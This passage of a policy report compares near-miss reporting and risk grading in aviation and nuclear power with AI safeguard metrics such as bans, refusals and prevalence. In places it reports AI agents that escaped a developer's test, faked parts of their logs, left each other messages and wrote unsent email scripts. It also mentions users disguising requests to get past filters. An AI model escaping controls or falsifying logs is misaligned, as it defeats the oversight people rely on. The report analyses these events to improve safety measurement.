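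The figure of 15,214 is uncertain. NTSB chair Homendy said in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system (FlightGlobal). *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) traces the first estimates to an FAA programme that pools and analyses safety data, and notes that later estimates conflicted with them. The NTSB's final report uses FAA data on two helicopter routes from January 2018 to February 2025, and gives 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet. These totals differ from 15,214 partly because they cover different years and use different distances. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of them.

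These counts all describe things that happened often, and the FAA could have made any of them before the collision. Homendy said it could have used the data "any time". Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed encounters one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule. "The pattern was missed", she said, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. A helicopter could fly the published route beneath a landing jet without breaking any rule, so a reviewer looking only for violations might pass every case.

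After a near miss at the same place in 2013, a working group recommended that the FAA remove or move the helicopter route, but the FAA declined, according to Firehouse's *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*. FAA rules required an annual review of such routes, but the agency could not show the NTSB any record of one for Washington. Price said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. The Army had no programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in reporting systems, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. About six weeks after the collision, the FAA took the dangerous stretch of the route off its charts.

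Important warnings are easier to pick out after a crash. Thousands of encounters had ended safely, and an analyst in 2023 could not have known which later one would end in a collision. But a map of the encounters showed several clusters, including one around the place where the aircraft later collided, and the working group had already singled out the route. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

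The earlier safe outcomes may have increased the risk. Controllers at Washington often let helicopter pilots keep clear of planes by eye. According to Homendy's account of the collision, this had worked so many times that a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing, especially when busy. The managers Dillon and Tinsley studied made a similar error when they counted near misses as successes. Controllers also heard the tower's automatic conflict alerts so often that the alerts had become less effective as warnings. Homendy cites an estimate, based on a study of 607 such alerts at various facilities, that 81–87% of alerts are a nuisance.

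### Design lessons from nine industries

Washington had reporting systems, but the organisation that ran them had reasons not to look at the reports. Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They sorted the systems by seven features: purpose, who reports to whom, type of incident, how close the danger came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what the recipient does afterwards.

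Wei and Heim's main finding is that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, since people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. In the nine industries, regulators usually receive the compulsory reports, while bodies without enforcement powers more often run the confidential systems. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for a voluntary, confidential system. They also warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could embarrass it, which closely fits what Price said about the FAA's managers.

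Another lesson is to collect reports from everyone who might see part of the problem. Pesticides harm both farm workers and people who eat the crops, so doctors, laboratories, poison control centres, state governments and several federal agencies all pass on information. AI products reach people through similarly long chains. Wei and Heim argue that independent AI incident databases do not fill this role because they lack support from industry and government and often lack the details needed to learn from a case. A private database can work with that support. For example, dam engineers and federal programmes both contribute to a national directory of dam incidents.

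Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting systems, so their comparison shows how established systems work, but not whether systems with these features prevent more accidents than systems without them.

### Proposals for AI

In 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. Existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on media reports, which mostly cover harm that has already happened. Shrishak wanted developers and the organisations that deploy their products to share how they had prevented serious incidents, which media reports seldom explain.

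Three other schemes offer parts of a reporting system for AI. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a national reporting hub that would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in 2026 by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, would mainly cover AI security incidents. In August 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) added AI errors and near misses to the health care reporting network it has run since 1972.

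| | ASRS | FAS hub (proposed) | SAFE (proposed) | ECRI's channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the reports? | NASA | Probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and does not enforce them | Participating organisations, with governments as observers | ECRI |
| Who can report? | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others | Companies, researchers, civil society and the public | Participating organisations | Clinicians and health care organisations |
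| What does the reporter get? | Protection from penalties for inadvertent violations | Confidentiality, and earlier or fuller access to the data | A share in what the members learn | Confidentiality, and the findings of ECRI's investigation |
| What do outsiders see? | An anonymous database, alerts and a monthly bulletin | Some of the data, in less detail | Possibly some findings | Hazard reports |

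None of the three quite matches NASA's position. NIST comes fairly close, since it works with AI companies but does not regulate them. Under the FAS proposal, however, the hub's staff could share reports with the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense, and might pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission while taking "steps" to limit retribution. That could make a company's lawyers wary of reporting. NASA can promise people who report more protection because it deletes the names.

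Accascina objects that no public body would have NASA's role in SAFE, so the companies whose systems fail would help decide what counts as an incident. He also thinks its publication rules are vague. He would keep reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company could review. His case for giving international institutions a role partly reflects his career in the United Nations system, but the problem he identifies does not depend on that background.

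ECRI's channel already exists and looks the most like ASRS. ECRI is neither the regulator nor the vendor, and thousands of hospitals could supply reports. It asks for errors that staff caught before they reached a patient as well as those that got through. But the number of reports may stay low. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly in charge of quality, safety or compliance, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Near misses that a third of the people responsible for safety might not recognise will often go unreported. The sample is too small and selective to give a rate for hospitals in general.

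### Obstacles at the frontier developers

Removing names protects pilots because there are so many of them. Without his name, Accascina's report could have come from almost anyone who flew in California. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers could easily trace a nameless report of agents that flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages to OpenAI. Whoever held the reports could instead publish only the general lesson, for example that agents in a test may find a place to leave each other messages. That would help other developers check their own tests, but readers couldn't verify the event behind the lesson.

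Pilots also have a personal reason to report their mistakes, because doing so protects the licence they need to earn a living. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear being fired or sued by an employer, which immunity from a regulator would not prevent. Croxton and colleagues therefore add whistleblower protection to their proposal. A company that reports on itself wants protection from regulators, plaintiffs and bad publicity. Anyone designing a scheme for AI would have to decide which of these reporters to protect.

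An ASRS report is usually one person's account of a few minutes in the air, and NASA can delete the identifying parts without losing the point. The evidence of an AI near miss may lie in thousands of log records of what a model did, including what its users typed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Destroying the originals, as NASA does, would protect users, but it would remove the evidence needed to check whether a safeguard had stopped the harm. It would also conflict with LawAI's proposal that developers preserve evidence of incidents.

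Aviation can also detect some near misses that nobody reports. The NTSB could count the Washington encounters after the crash, even though the Army had reported so little. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers and radar operators can see aircraft for themselves, while a body that relied on AI companies to volunteer evidence could not see incidents directly. Accascina agreed but replied that SAFE would at least create a common record, which does not exist now. The target of an attack sometimes sees it, as Hugging Face did. But if an agent gets around a control inside its developer's own network, only the developer can see it unless outsiders have access to the logs.

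Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. Aviation's conditions for immunity would rule out the worst cases. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, so it would probably count as an accident and get no protection. The email scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote but never ran would probably qualify if the company reported them within ten days. The rule about the previous five years would work badly for AI companies. Most pilots can go five years without a violation, but a company that runs thousands of agents could lose its protection at the first finding and then have little reason to report anything else until the five years were up. If the rule applied to each employee instead, the company could repeat the same near miss and keep its protection by reporting it under a different engineer's name.

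Carelessness is a harder problem, since a violation can be inadvertent and still negligent. The FAA waives penalties for such violations by pilots, who have a strong reason to be careful because they are in the plane. The people who configure an AI test are seldom the ones a mistake would hurt. Lawmakers could therefore copy only one of aviation's two protections. They could bar a regulator from using a voluntary report against the company that filed it, as the FAA's rules do, but let the regulator impose penalties based on other evidence. With a frontier developer, most of that evidence would be in the company's own logs, so this would work only if the regulator had the power to demand them.

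## Grading how close an event came to disaster

A count of events becomes useful once somebody grades each one by how likely it was to end in disaster. Only 85 of the 15,214 close encounters near Washington's airport were very close. If controllers had halved the total by keeping the more distant pairs further apart, but the 85 had stayed the same, the count would have looked much better and the chance of a collision would hardly have changed.

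The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has graded events this way for more than forty years. In 1978 a review group advised it to study real mishaps with the methods engineers already used to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979.

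### Taking the event as given

The NRC measures every event against one kind of disaster, damage to the reactor core. A *precursor* is an event that raised the probability of core damage above a set level. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how staff find precursors. Plants must report failures of safety equipment and certain other events. A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, reads 100 to 200 of these reports a year and sets aside about 85% of them because they meet none of the criteria for a closer look. An NRC analyst studies the rest.

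The NRC has a computer model of each plant, which traces the combinations of failures that would damage the core. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. However likely the storm was, the analyst sets outside power to "lost" in the model, marks as failed any equipment that was broken or out for maintenance that day, and leaves everything else with its usual chance of failing. The model then gives the probability that the core would have been damaged, which the NRC calls the *conditional core damage probability*.

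A plant can also run for months with a broken safety system and no emergency. The analyst then calculates how much the probability of core damage rose over the time the fault lasted, so duration matters a great deal. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who closed the wrong valve, disabling a cooling system while its twin was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event stayed below the threshold for a precursor. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, a ventilation fan controller in a generator room was faulty for 274 days, and that fault counted as a precursor.

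The analyst first calculates the risk assuming no help from the crew, then gives credit for repairs or workarounds. To get credit for a backup system, a plant must show that written procedures for it existed at the time, that operators had trained on it and that they would have had time to use it. Equipment installed afterwards gets no credit. Without these rules, a plant could understate the seriousness of almost any near miss by claiming that its staff would have found a solution.

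According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is a precursor if the probability of core damage reaches 1 in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. Some plants have a higher minimum threshold for events in which an emergency has actually begun. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 carried a 6-in-a-million chance of core damage, but it did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold for such events was 18 in a million.

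Precursors include failures that were nobody's fault. Another NRC programme grades plants' mistakes, generally one at a time, while the precursor analysts look at everything that was out of order at the same time, including equipment properly taken out for maintenance.

### When barriers fail together

In a hypothetical example, a reactor has lost its normal supply of cooling water, and three backup pumps remain, any one of which can keep the core cool. The steam pump fails 1 time in 10, the large electric pump 1 time in 20 and the small electric pump 1 time in 50. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000.

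Now suppose that both electric pumps draw on one power supply, and that the large pump fails only when the supply does. The small pump then fails whenever the large one does. Its rate of 1 in 50 came from tests with the power on, so it offers no protection when the power is off. The chance of losing all three pumps is 0.1 × 0.05, or 5 in 1,000, which is fifty times higher. On the NRC's scale, an important precursor has become a significant one, although every pump has the same test record as before. What the analyst needs for each barrier is the chance that it fails *given that the others already have*:

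P(all fail) = P(steam) × P(large | steam) × P(small | steam and large)

Several of the significant precursors the NRC has identified since 1969 are failures of this kind. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, two breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically stuck because the same part had jammed in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Both breakers jammed again three days later. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads from the water treatment system clogged the strainers of all three backup pumps.

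The highest figure on the list is for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in 10. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks through a wall set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and operators kept it cool with pumps normally used for other purposes. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires inside the plant, so analysts have to assess that risk separately, using whatever studies exist.

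### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel. The NRC had warned plants about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, so staff inspected them and found that three had leaked. In March, one of the three tipped over while workers were repairing it. They cleared away the boric acid around it and found a cavity in the steel about five inches long and four to five inches wide. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the only metal left at the thinnest part was the vessel's stainless steel lining, about 3/8 of an inch thick.

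The lining held and nobody was hurt, but NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) still ranks the event among the most serious in American nuclear safety history. If the lining had burst, pumps would have had to replace the escaping water, eventually by recirculating what had collected in a sump. But debris could have clogged the sump, and a design flaw might have disabled the high-pressure pumps during recirculation. The analysts counted the cavity and the weak backups together and estimated the risk at 6 in 1,000, or about 1 in 170.

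That figure took a long time to produce because it required an estimate of how likely the lining was to burst, which depended on laboratory work on the damaged steel. Reyes (2004), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reported that the preliminary analysis went out for review in September 2004, two and a half years after workers found the cavity. The programme's goal was to finish an analysis in four to twelve months.

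No later event on the NRC's list has reached 1 in 1,000. King (2026), in *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, told the commissioners that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for a report to Congress. A significant precursor would count towards those criteria.

Adding up the grades gives a rough check on them. If they are right, the sum should be close to the number of similar events that ended in core damage. The NRC lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002, and their probabilities add up to about 1.1. Two events account for two-thirds of that sum, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. One other event in those years, at Three Mile Island, did damage a core, and the NRC leaves it off the list for that reason. So the grades look about right, but one accident is a weak test, because it would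 also be unsurprising if the true expected number were 0.3 or 3.

Davis-Besse has six earlier entries on the list. In one, from September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The NRC had no precursor programme in 1977, but it later put the chance of core damage in the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000.

### Fewer minor events, fewer disasters?

The NRC publishes its results every year, most recently in the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and keeps a searchable public database of precursors. In 2024 it received 165 event reports, analysed 24 of them and found nine precursors. Inspectors found one more that no plant had submitted in an event report. The total of ten counts a generator fault at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania twice, once for each of the plant's two reactors.

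Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If plants had prevented half of the other 72 at every level of risk, the count would have fallen by almost half but the total risk by less than a fifth.

Many safety managers have expected disasters to become rarer as harmless events do. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People draw the ratio as a pyramid, and some took it to mean that removing the harmless events at the bottom would remove the disasters at the top in proportion.

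Critics reply that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Suppose a factory has 300 harmless events a year, of which 290 are slips and 10 are gas leaks. A slip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody, and a leak has a 1 in 100 chance. Halving the slips would lower the count from 300 to 155 but reduce the risk of a death by less than 2%. Halving the leaks would reduce that risk by almost half but lower the count only to 295, so a manager who watched the total would choose to reduce slips.

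An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later reviewed BP's refineries and concluded that the company had wrongly taken its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

The NRC's records also conflict with the simple reading. Reyes found that between fiscal years 1993 and 2002, precursors in the lowest band (1 to 10 in a million) became significantly more common and those in the next band up significantly less common. Changes in the NRC's methods may explain part of this, and the staff planned to investigate. In another report, NRC staff found that the total risk from precursors had fallen over 20 years, although precursors from failed diesel generators had increased.

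The pyramid is easier to defend when it covers a single kind of event. Fewer gas leaks should mean fewer gas explosions, as long as the remaining leaks are no worse than before, and checking this requires grading the leaks by severity.

### What AI developers would need

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it changes quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about what its risks are. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. Most of the problems with applying the precursor method to AI concern its inputs.

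The NRC can use a single scale because all the events it grades lead towards core damage. AI developers would need to grade events against several outcomes, such as a user building a weapon or an agent escaping its operator's control, with a separate list of barriers for each. Their existing barriers are training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring what agents do, limiting network access, and banning accounts. But no regulator is known to hold a model of how these barriers fit together at each company, as the NRC does for each plant. Some barriers lie outside the company, such as a bank that stops a fraudulent payment.

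Some of these barriers have known failure rates. A developer can send a filter thousands of forbidden requests and count how many get through. But a pump's failure rate comes from repeated tests of a machine that changes little, and nobody is trying to find the conditions in which it fails. Attackers keep the requests that work, so a filter's score on last year's attacks will probably overstate how well it works now. Old measurements also become doubtful when the model is replaced, and an AI developer would have replaced its model several times in the time the NRC took to produce its preliminary figure for Davis-Besse. Outsiders have much less evidence about how often alert reviewers or network limits around a test fail, and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

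Nuclear plants test their emergency generators on a schedule, and when one fails, analysts may find that it had not been working since the last test it passed. An AI developer could easily adopt this practice by planting a forbidden action in its own systems every week to check whether its monitors detect it. If they miss it, other events might also have gone undetected since the last test the monitors passed.

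The hardest requirement to meet is that safeguards fail independently. Two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same disguised request. Unlike a stuck valve, an agent that can get round one control may use the same skill on the next. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test, for example, also faked parts of their logs. So a developer that multiplies the failure rates of its three safeguards could easily be as far off as the estimate for the invented reactor.

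The developer can avoid multiplying by attacking all the safeguards at once and counting how often the whole set fails. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need some 30,000 attempts with no successes. That is feasible for automated attacks on filters, but not where the last safeguard is a person reading an alert. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the test.

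### A coarser scale for now

Until such figures exist, a scale with a few levels is the better choice. The NRC often uses one. It sorts the risk from plants' mistakes into four colours, from green (under 1 in a million) to red (1 in 10,000 or more), with each boundary ten times the one below. For seven of the ten precursors in 2024, the annual report gives only the label "white" instead of a calculated figure. An early assessment in the NRC's files also found the simplified calculations in the first precursor study reasonable for ranking events.

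AI has no probabilities to attach to the boundaries yet, but an investigator can usually establish what stood between an event and the harm. A scale might look like this, with invented cases:

| Level | What prevented the harm | At the pool | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A safeguard held, and a separate one that had passed a recent test stood behind it | The latch holds while a parent sits by the water | A network limit stops an email, which a reviewer would also have had to approve |
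| Medium | A safeguard held, with nothing reliable behind it | The latch holds and nobody is home | The network limit stops the email, and nobody reviews what agents send |
| High | No safeguard held | A visitor happens to look out of the window | The agent writes a script to send the email and never runs it |

Each report would also need to state the worst harm the event could plausibly have caused, because a high grade for a misdirected newsletter matters less than a medium grade for a cyberattack.

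Two events at the same level of the scale could differ in risk by a factor of fifty. Adding up levels doesn't give an estimate of the harm a safeguard averted, so the grades can help decide which events to investigate first, but not how much credit a company deserves. A company that grades its own events also has a reason to conclude that a second safeguard would surely have worked. The NRC limits this problem by grading events itself. It gives the plant 30 days to comment and publishes its detailed analyses. A similar arrangement for AI would need a grader with access to the company's logs.

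A coarse scale need not be permanent, because events can be graded years later. The NRC's first report graded events up to thirteen years old. Someone could regrade this year's AI events once better failure rates exist, provided that each record lists which safeguards were switched on, which had passed a recent test and which the agent or user got past.

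## Counting what safeguards caught: blocked requests, refusals, bans and takedowns

The NRC can look at events one at a time because nuclear plants send it only 100 to 200 reports a year. Safeguards at AI companies act far more often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Nobody can investigate that many bans individually, so companies publish totals.

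### What companies publish

Anthropic's earlier totals were much smaller. Its *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 for the next half-year. The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the half-year after that. A ban can follow a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on where people may use Claude. The total can therefore include both an extortionist and a student who logs in from an unsupported country for help with an essay. Anthropic doesn't publish how many bans fall under each rule.

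OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't give a total for banned accounts, but it does give the number of reports the company sent to the CyberTipline, a US hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation. OpenAI counted 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the hotline, and US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it.

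Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. For 12,614 of them, software matched a file to the digital fingerprint, or *hash*, of known abuse material. A classifier that looks for new material produced another 2,018. OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports, but it may have more users, or more who upload images, so the difference doesn't show that its users are more dangerous.

Both companies also publish case studies of people they have banned. OpenAI had disrupted and described more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

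Social media companies publish totals of the posts they remove. The EU's Digital Services Act also generally requires online platforms to send their reasons for each removal to the European Commission, which publishes them in a database. The act also requires regular reports, such as Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which covers Facebook, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers some features of its chatbot. Both the database and the companies' totals include only what platforms acted on, so a platform that misses more violations reports fewer of them.

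### What a count can prove

A count of interceptions shows that a safeguard is running and that people are attempting something, and with enough detail it also shows what they are attempting. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over a year. They found 560 that used Claude to develop malware and 54 that used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. These cases are evidence against the claim that hackers have no use for chatbots. But the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic banned more than two million accounts for all reasons in 2025, so the proportions may not hold for other banned accounts.

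A ban can come too late to prevent harm. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that used Claude at every stage, including the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic disrupted both operations, which may have prevented further thefts, but these victims had already lost their data. An analyst should record such cases as both harm events and bans.

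Detection sometimes starts outside the company that bans the accounts. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The accounts OpenAI then banned count as interceptions, but they don't show that its own monitoring would have found the ring.

A count of refusals leaves out the harmful requests that a model answered. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, that asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The model refused to write personal attacks on him, but it did write comments for the same group, whose members posed online as Americans complaining that data centres had raised their electricity bills. The group also used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around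 OpenAI's block on access from China.

### From interceptions to harm averted

To get from a count to an estimate of harm averted, an analyst has to multiply it by four other quantities:

harm averted = interceptions × share truly harmful × chance of success if unblocked × chance of no other route × harm per success

In an invented example, people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are dangerous, each with a different person seeking help to cause one serious harm. The developer's filter catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,050 blocked conversations is dangerous.

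Suppose that 2% of the 95 people would have succeeded with the chatbot's help, which makes 1.9 expected harms. Suppose also that half of that 2% succeed anyway by another route, such as a rival's model. The filter's 100,095 blocks then averted about one expected harm (0.95).

Subtracting the harm that occurred from the baseline harm gives the same answer. Without the filter, the 100 people would have caused two harms. With it, the five people it misses cause 0.1 on average and the blocked people who use another route cause 0.95, for a total of 1.05, which is 0.95 fewer than without the filter.

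The two chances in the middle of the formula are hard to estimate, and they depend on each other. Someone skilled enough to succeed with a chatbot's help is probably also better than average at finding a substitute. The last chance must therefore be the share of people with no other route among those who would have succeeded. Using the share among all blocked people would probably overstate the harm the filter prevented.

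The result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate. If the chance of success were 0.2% instead of 2%, the filter would have averted about a tenth of a harm, and if it were 20%, nine or ten. Trials that measure uplift can narrow this range, but a count of blocked requests can't.

Published cases offer some evidence on the other factors. OpenAI found that most posts from the two influence campaigns it described in June 2026 drew little or no engagement, so stopping the campaigns probably averted little harm, at least at that stage. On other routes, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and that some use several AI models. OpenAI has also described a Chinese strategy for covert online operations that relies on models the operators run on their own machines. A ban from ChatGPT would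 only inconvenience those operators.

### Why the counts rise

The table changes one thing at a time in the invented example.

| What changes | Blocks | Harms averted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 100,095 | 0.95 |
| The filter gets worse and catches only 50% of dangerous conversations | 100,050 | 0.5 |
| A stricter rule flags 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1% | 1,000,094 | 0.95 |
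| The number of dangerous people doubles | 100,190 | 1.9 |
| Each dangerous person tries up to ten times and stops once an attempt gets through | 100,762 | 0.6 |

The number of blocks rises tenfold under the stricter rule, although the filter prevents no more harm than before. The number hardly changes when the filter loses almost half its ability to stop dangerous people. Both results occur because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones.

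The last row assumes that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. After ten attempts, about 40% of the dangerous people have gotten an answer, so the filter averts less harm while recording more blocks. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter may catch the same request every time, or a person may learn from each refusal how to disguise the next one. A developer could limit the problem by counting people instead of attempts and recording whether a blocked person later got an answer.

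Counts can also rise because a law has become stricter. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 323% more reports of child sex trafficking than in 2024 and 158% more of adults enticing children online. Congress had passed the REPORT Act in 2024, which requires companies to report both crimes. NCMEC considers the new trafficking figures a more realistic measure of the crime, which implies that the earlier figures were too low, so the increase can't show how much trafficking itself grew.

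By NCMEC's count, CyberTipline reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had scanned data for training models and found possible abuse images in it. None of those reports contained information that police could act on, and none concerned anybody trying to misuse a chatbot. Another version of NCMEC's page gives "more than 400,000" for 2025, which is close to the total without Amazon. Only about 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. A newspaper could correctly say that AI-linked reports had multiplied by 22 in a year or by six, depending on which 2025 total it used.

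The number of files also differs from the number of separate images and the number of children. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, 48% of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Removing a copy of a known image spares the victim another circulation, but the number of copies removed is not the number of children protected. OpenAI may also file several reports on one user or image, and it counts later additions to a report separately.

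Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, and it doesn't publish a reason. More users, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups could each have caused the increase. The earlier rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million might be partly due to a wider description of what the count covers. Anthropic's August 2025 page described bans only for breaches of the usage policy, while the January 2026 page added the terms of service and country restrictions. That description did not change again, so it can't explain the later increase.

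Grading the cases that safeguards catch helps, though better detection can change the grades too. Guru and colleagues scored the 832 accounts from 0 to 100 on the threat each person posed, how much the model could contribute and the likely effect. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also found more people asking for help with live operations inside networks, which supports their view that the danger grew.

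A low count is also hard to interpret. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of those sent more than 75% of all company reports. The companies that sent none may have had nothing to report, or may not have looked.

### Measures that show more

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a measure of what its safeguards missed. *Prevalence* is the share of views that went to posts breaking a rule. Meta estimates it for the whole platform from a sample of content labeled by reviewers. A prevalence of 0.09% means that 9 of every 10,000 views were of a violating post. If Meta removes more posts but prevalence stays the same, users are no less exposed than before.

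Meta loosened its enforcement in early 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta took down less content and cut its mistakes by about half, while the prevalence of violent and graphic posts on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise to people sharing more such posts and partly to its own efforts to avoid mistakes. A reader who saw only the drop in takedowns could have concluded that users were behaving better.

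Reported prevalence can also change when nothing has changed for users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in the figure for violent posts on Facebook to training that helped reviewers label samples more accurately. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in the figure for nudity on Instagram to better measurement, with no actual increase in views. The same edition described another rise, in violent content on Facebook, that was a real drawback of changes made to reduce mistakes. Social Media Today reports that retraining reviewers raised several figures again in the third quarter of 2025.

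Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes the prevalence of violating content as consistent in the first half of 2026. New prevalence figures may soon, once again, not be comparable with earlier ones, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help measure prevalence in future editions. Meta could keep the figures comparable by labeling the same samples with both the old and new methods for a few quarters and publishing both results.

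Another of Meta's measures, the *proactive rate*, is easy to misread. It is the share of the violating posts Meta acted on that it found before any user reported them. Suppose a platform has 100,000 violating posts and removes 1,000, of which it found 990 itself. Its proactive rate is 99%, even though 99,000 violating posts are still up. The rate can't show what the platform missed because it counts only posts the platform acted on.

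Error rates measure how often a safeguard harms people who have broken no rule. Meta first reported its *enforcement precision* for the third quarter of 2025, when it was about 90%. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The invented chatbot filter has a precision of about 0.1%, although it wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Its precision is low because dangerous conversations are very rare, while posts that break Meta's rules are common. Precision is therefore a fair way to compare two safeguards only if the things they look for are about equally common.

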